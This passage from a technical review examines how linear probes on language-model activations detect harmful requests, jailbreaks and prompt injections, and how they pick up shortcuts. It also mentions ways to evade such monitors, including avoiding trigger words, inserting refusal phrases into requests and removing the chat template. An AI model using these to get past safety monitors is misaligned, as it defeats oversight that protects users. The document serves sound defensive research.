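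GPT-4 wrote the plain requests, both harmful and harmless, and the harmless ones resemble harmful ones in their keywords or topics. GPT-4 and Mixtral, an open model, then rewrote plain requests using tactics from real users' jailbreaks. Each harmful rewrite used two to seven randomly chosen tactics, and the harmless rewrites came from the same system.

In *WildTeaming at Scale*, a chat model trained on general instructions plus only the two harmful cells refused 54.4% of new harmless prompts in jailbreak form, compared with 1.6% when it was trained on all four cells. A model trained on only the plain requests refused 1.2% of those harmless prompts, but harmful jailbreaks succeeded against it 57.5% of the time, compared with 1.7% with all four cells.

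The harmless prompts made much less difference on XSTest, where refusals of safe questions fell from 10.0% to 8.8%. The general instructions may already have kept that rate low. These results are relevant to probes because a linear probe tested by Mishra and colleagues, described earlier, flagged most harmless requests in jailbreak templates. A developer could train a probe on the same four cells, but this experiment measured refusals by a chat model.

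A dataset with harmless lookalikes can still have shortcuts. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for WildJailbreak's plain requests. Its F1 score was 99.1% on a random tenth of the same data. Probes of the same design scored 82.7% when trained and tested on BeaverTails and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0, another safety dataset. WildJailbreak's score may be higher because its labels are clearer or because the tasks differ, since BeaverTails labels whole question-answer pairs. It may also be higher because GPT-4 wrote the two classes of request from different instructions, and any habit that came from those instructions would appear in both the training and test prompts. A text-only baseline on the same split would help to distinguish these explanations.

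### What production probes train on

The probes that large developers describe use harmless lookalikes too. For the Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues combined five kinds of training data:

- ordinary prompts, from user traffic and from the data used to train Gemini
- short harmless security questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software flaw
- longer harmless conversations about security
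- short attack requests
- longer conversations that begin innocently and become malicious

The longer harmless conversations imitate the gradual build-up of the malicious ones but never turn harmful. Without them, the probe could predict the label from length and a security topic. Kramár and colleagues held out jailbreaks, attacks rewritten as stories and extremely long prompts from training to test the probe on them.

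The probe Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, 6.7% of the short security questions and 11.5% of the longer harmless conversations. It missed 8.6% of short attacks and 26.3% of the longer ones. Training on harmless lookalikes didn't bring the false alarm rate on them down to the rate on ordinary prompts. The threshold may be part of the reason, because the validation data contained no lookalikes and they were willing to accept some false alarms on lookalikes to avoid false alarms on ordinary traffic. The results don't show how the probe would have done without lookalikes in its training data.

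Anthropic has a language model generate harmful and permissible examples from a constitution, a written list of what is and isn't allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes this method for separate classifiers that screen requests and replies, and adds large pools of harmless text to limit false alarms. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on this type of data about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

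Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on the probabilities that a larger classifier assigned to each conversation, although ordinary 0 and 1 labels worked about as well. Using more than a quarter of the data didn't improve the probe. On a collection of human jailbreak attempts, it was nearly as good as a classifier made from a complete language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. For future work, the researchers suggest training data closer to real traffic, as well as synthetic examples aimed at the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests.

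Adding more harmless lookalikes may not be enough. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, which has several authors from Anthropic, notes that the training data of Cunningham and colleagues already included a lot of harmless text from the sensitive fields, but false alarms persisted. The paper attributes this partly to the way probes combine the scores of individual tokens, which lets a few alarming words determine the result. If that is right, the developer has to change the probe as well as the data.

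### Labelling parts of a conversation

Giving a whole conversation a single label creates another shortcut. Suppose a user asks for malware, and the model refuses and explains how to report a vulnerability instead. If the whole conversation is labeled harmful, training also raises the probe's scores on the refusal and the advice. The probe may then learn to treat anything related to malware as harmful.

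Alfano and colleagues therefore use a language model to divide each conversation into passages that each contain one request, action or explanation. Each passage is then labeled using a fixed set of questions about the company's policy, based only on the conversation up to that point. The request for malware counts as harmful and the refusal as harmless, so the same conversation supplies both labels, and its source and general topic can't predict which label a passage gets.

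When the answers leave a passage ambiguous, it gets no label. It stays in the input as context, but the probe's score on it doesn't contribute to the training loss. This avoids some wrong labels but leaves fewer examples near the boundary, where they would be the most informative.

Their starting scenarios also include both harmful and harmless examples of the same topic where possible. Scanning a network, for example, can be either, depending on its purpose. Purely defensive work such as writing patches is always harmless, and deploying a worm is always harmful, so those topics are legitimate evidence of whether a scenario is harmful.

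Labelling passages could introduce new cues. Refusals contain standard phrases, such as "I can't help with that", which now mark harmless text, and an attacker could try including them in a request. The speaker could also be a cue if most harmful passages come from users. Alfano and colleagues reduce that risk by giving harmful and harmless passages equal weight in training and balancing speaker roles the same way.

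### Breadth and depth

A developer with a limited budget has to choose between more kinds of prompt and more prompts of each kind. Checkervarty studied this choice for three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone and replies that follow the user's instructions. The tests covered 14 kinds of conversation, and the training sets ranged from 10 to 590 synthetic conversations.

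On Gemma-3-27B, the largest model, probes for harmful replies were close to their best performance with 80 conversations. With the more detailed instructions, going from 80 to 590 conversations raised their average AUROC by 0.01 to 0.06, depending on the generator, while probes for instruction-following gained 0.08 to 0.21. The harm probes needed more data on smaller models: they levelled off at 170 conversations on a 12-billion-parameter model but were still improving at 590 on models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters.

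The explanation is how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation works on the others. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind and measured their AUROC on the rest. The table also shows how many conversations a probe needed to reach half of its total improvement on a given kind, both when it trained only on that kind and when it trained on a mixture.

| Concept | Kinds | AUROC on other kinds, synthetic | AUROC on other kinds, real | Needed, same kind only | Needed, mixture |
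|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 4 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 7 | 8 |
| Harmful reply | 4 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 7 | 18 |
| Instruction-following | 6 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 11 | 117 |

The last two columns are medians for synthetic data. For every concept, a probe needs about 10 conversations to learn a single kind. For high-stakes situations, training on conversations between doctors and patients also improves the probe on tool-using agents, so it hardly matters which kinds are in the training set. A mixture without the kind being tested still gave 95% of the improvement. For instruction-following, learning to recognise unjustified refusals does little to help a probe recognise answers that contradict a document. Each kind needs its own examples, and leaving one out loses a third of the improvement. Harmful replies are in between, but closer to high-stakes situations.

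Checkervarty turns this into a rule of thumb. If there are K kinds and the AUROC on other kinds is T, a mixture needs about

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many conversations as a single kind would. When T = 1, every kind covers the others and R = 1. When T = 0.5, which is chance, R = K. For harmful replies in real conversations, K = 4 and T = 0.75 give R = 2.5, which is also the measured value. On real data the rule was within a factor of two for 12 of the 14 kinds, and on synthetic data for 8 of 13.

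However, a shortcut can also produce high transfer. If a generator adds the same phrase to harmful examples of every kind, a probe that learns the phrase will transfer perfectly from one kind to another. All three concepts transferred better between synthetic kinds than between real ones. A shortcut shared across the synthetic kinds would produce this pattern, but so would synthetic examples that are clearer than real ones. Measuring T on real prompts is safer, even if only a few dozen are available.

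Two further experiments by Checkervarty suggest that cleaning the data has limited benefit. In the first, language models searched for conversations that the probe misclassified, and Checkervarty added each one to the training set with a minimally edited example of the opposite class. Ten rounds raised the average AUROC for harmful replies by less than 0.01. In the second, removing the conversations that were easiest for a word-count classifier to label had no measurable effect. The same generator wrote both classes, so word cues may not have been the main problem in this data.

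### How the repair can go wrong

*Editing can add a new shortcut.* If a model edits only one class, its style predicts the label, so the new examples weaken the old cue but add another. Liu and colleagues took their harmful requests from existing datasets and had GPT-4o write the harmless ones. In the data from Han and colleagues that Doda used, GPT-4 also rewrote prompts only for the harmless class. To avoid this, the developer can have the model rewrite the harmful prompts too, instructing it to keep them harmful, and use only rewritten prompts from both classes.

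*Rewriting can change the true label.* A request for an attack may become harmless when a model turns it into a story, and a supposedly harmless rewrite may still ask for something dangerous. Kramár and colleagues had a model judge whether the answers to their story versions were harmful. *WildTeaming at Scale* used two filters on its harmful jailbreaks, one for prompts that had drifted off topic and one for prompts that had become low-risk. Labels in existing data need checking too. A language model reviewed disputed examples in one of Checkervarty's tests for harmful replies and rejected about a sixth of them, mostly because the label described the user's request instead of the reply.

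*The probe may switch to a cue that nobody listed.* Liu and colleagues measured reliance on formatting by removing the chat template, the standard markers around a user's message. In a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, removing the template lowered the share of harmful requests that the model resisted by 6.5 percentage points. When the training also included the harmless requests with alarming words, the drop was 12.9 points. The model then refused far fewer harmless requests but relied more on the template, which a developer testing only for trigger words would have missed. A separate training step that hid the template from the model reduced the drop to 3.6 points.

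*Balancing removes useful evidence.* In real traffic, prompts with alarming words are more likely to be harmful, and a probe that ignores those words loses that information. The fall in resistance from 90.2% to 85.9% in the experiment by Liu and colleagues may be an example. In the two-feature model, the best compromise was to make about a quarter of the training prompts counterexamples. The right share for a real probe depends on how often the cue is misleading in its traffic, which can change. If attackers learn that the probe responds to certain words, they will evade it by avoiding those words, even if the cue was reliable at first. The argument for full balance is therefore strongest for cues that an attacker can easily change, such as wording and punctuation.

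### Retesting the rebuilt probe

The rebuilt training set is larger than the old one, and size alone can improve a probe. A fair comparison needs a control probe trained on the old data plus as many ordinary new prompts as the rebuild added. If the rebuilt probe does no better than the control on counterexamples, the work on the cells gave no benefit beyond that of the extra data.

The counterexamples for this test should come from a different writer than those in the training set. Tsatsos's probes, for example, were trained on many harmless but alarming prompts and still flagged about a third of such prompts from another benchmark. Testing them on held-out prompts from the same set would have given a much better result. The four-version test can then show whether phrasing still affects the score, and the text-only baseline can show whether the new prompts have introduced a word cue.

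New training data also shifts the scores, so the threshold has to be reset. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that each classifier flagged 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with a chatbot. This sets the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic, but the rate on specialists' harmless questions still has to be measured separately.

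## Correcting the probe instead of the data

Sometimes a developer can't rebuild the training set, for example because nobody is available to write and label new prompts. The developer can instead keep the existing prompts and change how much each one counts in training, which parts of the activation the probe can use, or where in the model the probe reads activations.

Fomin tried seven corrections that reweight the prompts or remove information about their source, and tested each by leaving out one dataset at a time:

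| Correction | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Weight each prompt by 1/n, where n is the size of its dataset | −1.0 |
| Weight each prompt by 1/√n | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance harmful and harmless prompts (two versions) | 0.0 and −0.1 |
| Train against a classifier that identifies the source | +0.4 |
| Remove 16 directions that identify the source | −1.75 |
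| Zero 22 suspect sparse-autoencoder features | +0.7 |

Fomin tested feature zeroing on Gemma-3-27B and the other corrections on Llama-3.1-8B. The gap between cross-validation and held-out datasets was 8.0 points on Gemma and 8.4 on Llama. No correction helped much, although the changes from the corrections appear to be in accuracy and can't be compared directly with the gaps, which are in AUROC. Fomin tuned the methods only moderately, so better settings may exist.

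### Reweighting prompts

Reweighting multiplies each prompt's loss by a weight before summing. If the weight is 1/n, where n is the number of prompts in the dataset, the 546 prompts from Deepset together count as much as the 15,000 from BIPIA, a set of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables. This stops large datasets from dominating, but a prompt's source still predicts its label just as well, because every AdvBench prompt is harmful whatever its weight.

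To weaken a cue, the weights have to depend on the cue and the label together, so that all four cells have the same total weight. In the invented training set from the previous section, only 15 of the 500 harmless prompts had a trigger word. Each of them would need about 32 times the weight of any other harmless prompt. The trigger word would then no longer predict the label, but half of the harmless class's weight would rest on 15 prompts. A standard formula for the effective number of examples is

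(Σw)² / Σw²

which gives about 58 here instead of 500. If a cell is empty, no weight can fill it, so reweighting can't help with a cue such as the source of single-label datasets.

Reweighting can also fail when the probe has more parameters than there are training prompts. Unpenalised logistic regression on separable data converges to the maximum-margin probe, which doesn't depend on how many copies of each prompt the data contains. Giving a prompt 32 times the weight is the same as adding 31 copies, so it doesn't change the final probe. Reweighting has a lasting effect only if training uses a penalty or stops early.

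### Hiding the source

Adversarial training adds a small trainable network g between the activation x and the probe. A harm classifier and a source classifier both receive its output, z = g(x). The source classifier learns to name the dataset, while g learns to minimise

L_harm − λ L_source

where the two terms are the classifiers' losses and λ sets how strongly to penalise information about the source. If this works, z is useful for detecting harm but not for naming the dataset.

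Removing source information from z conflicts with detecting harm when each dataset has only one label. If z contained no information about the source, AdvBench and Dolly prompts would have the same distribution of z, and no probe using z could separate them better than chance (AUROC 0.5). Eleven of the 17 datasets in Fomin's test have a single label. The effects on individual datasets were large and inconsistent, including a gain of 13 points on BIPIA and a loss of 9 on Mosscap. Fomin found no settings that both improved overall accuracy and gave stable results when training was repeated.

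A variant that avoids this conflict uses separate source classifiers for harmful and harmless prompts. The network then has to remove the difference between AdvBench and HarmBench, but not the one between AdvBench and Dolly. This variant isn't among the seven corrections that Fomin tested, and it would leave any cue that all the harmful datasets share, such as alarming words.

### Projecting out the source directions

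Projection is a more direct way to remove information about the source:

1. Train a linear classifier to name the dataset that each prompt came from.
2. Extract the main directions from its weights. For 17 datasets, 16 directions are enough, because only the differences between the 17 scores matter.
3. Remove the part of each activation that lies along those directions: x′ = x − VVᵀx, where the columns of V are the directions, scaled to length 1 and at right angles to each other.
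4. Train a new harm probe on x′.

Removing these 16 directions lowered overall performance by 1.75 points. In a control repeated ten times, Fomin removed 16 random directions, which lowered performance by only 0.02 points on average. The effects on individual datasets were much larger. Recall rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, from 71% to 93%, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, from 99% to about 65%. Both datasets contain hidden instructions, LLMail's in emails and InjecAgent's in the output of software tools.

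LLMail is nearly ten times as large as InjecAgent. If the overall result weights datasets by size, as Fomin's main accuracy figure does, LLMail raised it by about 2.0 points, and the other 16 datasets together must have lowered it by about 3.8 points.

The two-feature model shows how an overlap between source and harm directions could cause such losses. Suppose the training data consists of one harmful dataset with average activation (1, 2) and one harmless dataset with average (−1, −2), where the first number is harm (h) and the second is the cue (c). The direction that best identifies the dataset is (1, 2), which is also the direction of the harm probe. Removing it leaves only the combination 2h − c. This averages 2 − 2 = 0 for the harmful dataset and −2 + 2 = 0 for the harmless one, so the projection has removed the evidence of harm along with the cue, and the new probe has no difference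 in averages to learn from.

With 17 datasets, some of which contain both labels, the overlap is only partial, and 9.2% of the harm probe's weight vector lay within the source directions. Removing these directions can help on one dataset and hurt on another, depending on whether the lost information was misleading or useful there. On LLMail, it may have been misleading. When LLMail is left out of training, the harmless Enron emails could teach the probe that an email layout is a sign of safety, and the projection may remove that cue. On InjecAgent, the projection may have removed useful signs of hidden instructions. Fomin didn't trace either effect to particular features, so these explanations are guesses.

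The result also does not prove that overlap causes the gap between cross-validation and held-out datasets. Most of that gap could come from unfamiliar kinds of attack, which no projection would fix. Random directions are also a weak control, because activations usually vary little along most of them. Removing 16 high-variance directions might lower accuracy even if they had nothing to do with the source. Fomin therefore describes the results as consistent with overlap but not as proof that it causes the gap.

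Llorente-Saguer found a much larger loss from removing a single direction, the difference between the average AdvBench and average Alpaca activation. Across four chat models, a new harm direction fitted after the removal had an average AUROC of 0.598, compared with at least 0.97 on every model before it. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because the removal makes the two class averages identical in the fitting data. But when each class has a single source, the direction that separates AdvBench from Alpaca reflects both source and harm, so removing it can remove the harm signal too. Removing a different harm direction, fitted at the last token and about 73 degrees from the first, hardly affected detection.

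### Zeroing suspect features

A linear probe can also read the features of a sparse autoencoder, introduced earlier, instead of raw activations. It computes

s = Σ wⱼzⱼ + b

where zⱼ is the value of feature j and wⱼ is its weight. Zeroing a feature removes its term from the sum. Compared with projection, this has the advantage that a person can look at the prompts that activate a feature and judge whether it represents harm, a topic or an email layout.

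Fomin zeroed the features with low retention scores, meaning those whose weights fell sharply when a particular dataset was left out. This produced a gain of 0.7 points on Gemma, the only consistently positive result among the seven corrections. On Llama, removing the suspect features hardly changed the overall AUROC, although it rose 2.8 points on Deepset and fell 2.4 on Jayavibhav. Because features overlap, a developer may have to zero whole groups of related ones to have an effect.

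Training a probe on features instead of raw activations can affect its performance more than zeroing some of the features. On Llama, the probe on features had a pooled AUROC of 0.838 on held-out datasets, compared with 0.912 for the probe on raw activations. On Gemma, the probe on features did better, with 76.2% accuracy compared with 68.3% for the probe on raw activations.

### Changing the layer or token

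Changing the layer made a bigger difference than any of the seven corrections. On Llama, moving the probe from layer 25 to layer 27 raised average accuracy on held-out datasets from 74.2% to 82.3%. But most of this gain came from BIPIA, where accuracy rose from 14.2% to 59.9%. Recall on HarmBench stayed between 42.8% and 45.5% at all five layers tested. Changing the token, as described earlier, improved HarmBench recall more but lowered recall on LLMail.

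The best layer also depends on the model. Kale and Vishwanath found that their prompt-injection probes transferred worst from the earliest layers. The middle layer was best for three of their six models, but early layers were best for Qwen3.5.

A new position can also improve detection for the wrong reason. Mishra and colleagues moved Latent Guard, the monitor based on class averages, from the last token of the user's message to the last marker before the model's reply. Its median AUROC on reworded prompts rose from 0.62 to 0.78. When its threshold was set to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused, the share of harmful prompts it caught rose from 23% to 44%. The model refused 32% of the harmful prompts.

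However, the score just before the reply largely reflects whether the model is about to refuse. Mishra and colleagues tested this on pairs of models, using only prompts that one model refused and the other answered. For each model, they measured how well its monitor's score predicted its own refusals, then added the two AUROCs and subtracted 1. The result would be 0 if both scores depended only on the prompt and ranked the prompts in the same way, because the two models' refusals are exactly opposite. It was about 0.05 at the end of the message and 0.42 just before the reply. Using each model's probability of starting with a refusal as the score gave 0.49.

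A probe at the later position may therefore miss harmful requests that the model would answer, which are the ones a monitor most needs to catch. Training on more harm labels moved a linear probe away from the refusal signal, but it also removed the probe's advantage over the model's own refusals. The probe caught 8 percentage points more harmful prompts than the model refused when trained on 100 examples per class, but 2.5 points fewer when trained on 2,000.

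### Using several layers or tokens

In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) computed a harm score at every layer and combined the scores with logistic regression. They used nine models and seven safety benchmarks, leaving out one benchmark at a time. The best single-layer probe had an average AUROC of 0.842, while the multi-layer methods reached 0.889 to 0.898. The improvement was large on WildJailbreak, from 0.835 to as much as 0.990, but small on BeaverTails, from 0.754 to at most 0.767.

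Sim and Park's comparison of fitted linear probes with class averages is also relevant to shortcuts. When the training and test prompts came from the same benchmarks, combining fitted probes across layers gave an AUROC of 0.954, and combining scores based on class averages gave 0.911. On held-out benchmarks, both methods averaged 0.889. In a related comparison on the three benchmarks they had designated as hard, class averages did slightly better (0.837 against 0.825).

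One possible explanation is that a fitted probe relies more on faint but consistent cues than class averages do. In the earlier model, a fitted probe weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, whereas class averages weight it by the mean alone. If harm averages ±1 with a variance of 1, and a formatting cue averages ±0.2 with a variance of 0.01, a fitted probe gives the cue 20 times the weight of harm, while class averages give it a fifth. For a strong cue, such as alarming words, that averages ±2 with a variance of 1, both methods give the cue twice the weight of harm. Class averages might therefore reduce reliance on formatting without reducing reliance on alarming words. This would fit the results of Mishra and colleagues, whose linear probe did much better than Latent Guard on reworded prompts.

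A probe that reads every layer and every token needs more labels than one that reads a single layer at the last token. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained both on pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. The simpler probe approached its best performance with fewer labels in all five model families, but the larger one overtook it when labels were plentiful. On true and false statements, the larger probe needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best AUROC on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but only 240 on one with 72 billion.

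### Appending a classification instruction

Another option is to ask the model to classify the user's text and read the activation after that instruction. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, tested this on GPT-4o with questions such as "Does the passage contain violence?" They trained probes on English text and tested them on other languages, and trained probes on single messages and tested them on conversations. Among probes that performed equally well on the kind of text they were trained on, those using the instruction did as well or better on the new kind. Probes on sparse-autoencoder features did worse than ordinary probes in two of the four comparisons.

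In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin investigated which part of the instruction helps. They used three open models, leaving out one dataset at a time and scoring its malicious prompts against the shared harmless pool described earlier. Their main instruction, which is 29 tokens long, tells the model to begin its reply with "Input is malicious" or "Input is benign". The system discards the instruction after the probe reads its last token, so it doesn't affect the reply.

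The table shows the average change compared with no added text. The last three columns give the change in recall at a fixed 1% false positive rate, for the instructions where David and Fomin report it.

| Added text | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Qwen | AUROC, Gemma | Recall, Llama | Recall, Qwen | Recall, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 | – | – | – |
| "Read the message carefully" | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
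| Classify by length | −1.6 | +1.2 | +3.1 | – | – | – |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

The meaningless labels A and B improved AUROC about as much as "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin conclude that the request to classify matters more than the criterion. That fits the Gemma results, but asking Llama to classify by length lowered AUROC, so the criterion has some effect. It also matters at a strict threshold, where, on Llama, the A/B instruction lowered recall by 8.4 points and naming the real classes raised it by 19.6.

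For HarmBench on Llama, much of the gain came from adding any instruction at all. AUROC was 0.809 with no added text, 0.884 with the instruction to read carefully and 0.911 with the malicious/benign one. But the instruction to read carefully lowered AUROC on Mosscap from 0.828 to 0.634, so an average over datasets can hide large losses.

David and Fomin suggest that the instruction helps by aligning the harm directions of different datasets. On Gemma, the average cosine similarity between these directions was 0.18 without added text and 0.90 with a classification instruction. A direction derived from all but one dataset separated harmful from harmless prompts in the remaining dataset with an AUROC of 0.74 without the instruction and about 0.93 with it. On Llama, this AUROC was 0.93 even without an instruction, yet Llama gained the most from the malicious/benign instruction, so alignment can't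 be the whole explanation.

The A/B result shows that the gain doesn't depend on attack vocabulary in the instruction, but not that the probe ignores trigger words in the user's text, which were Wang and colleagues' concern. The instruction is the same for every prompt, so its words can't separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, but it could make alarming words in a prompt easier to detect. Testing the probe on XSTest or matched pairs, with the instruction in place, would help settle whether it relies on trigger words. David and Fomin claim only that the probe's scores transfer better to new datasets, not that it detects actual harmfulness.

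The instruction also helped probes that combine all tokens. On Llama, these probes had an AUROC of 0.920 to 0.934 without an instruction, compared with 0.898 for probes that read only the last token. Adding an instruction raised the best result to 0.958. However, combining tokens can let a few alarming words determine the score.

### Choosing a correction

Changing the layer, token or added text is usually the best first step, because this has produced larger gains than removing information about the source. Any correction can shift the probe's scores, so the developer has to reset the threshold and remeasure the false positive rate.

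| Correction | Worth trying when | Test to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight the four cells | Every cell has at least a few dozen prompts | Counterexamples from a new writer |
| Adversarial training or projection | Most datasets contain both labels | Leave-one-dataset-out test, with results for each dataset, and matched pairs to check for lost information about harm |
| Zero features | A probe on the features does as well as one on raw activations | Leave-one-dataset-out test after retraining, and the four-version test for the suspected cue |
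| Change the layer or token | The developer can still run the model on the training prompts | XSTest, and harmful requests that the model answers |
| Combine layers or tokens | A single-layer probe transfers poorly and there are enough labels for a larger one | Leave-one-dataset-out test, XSTest and matched pairs |
| Add a classification instruction | The developer controls how the model runs | Leave-one-dataset-out test and XSTest, both with the instruction in place |
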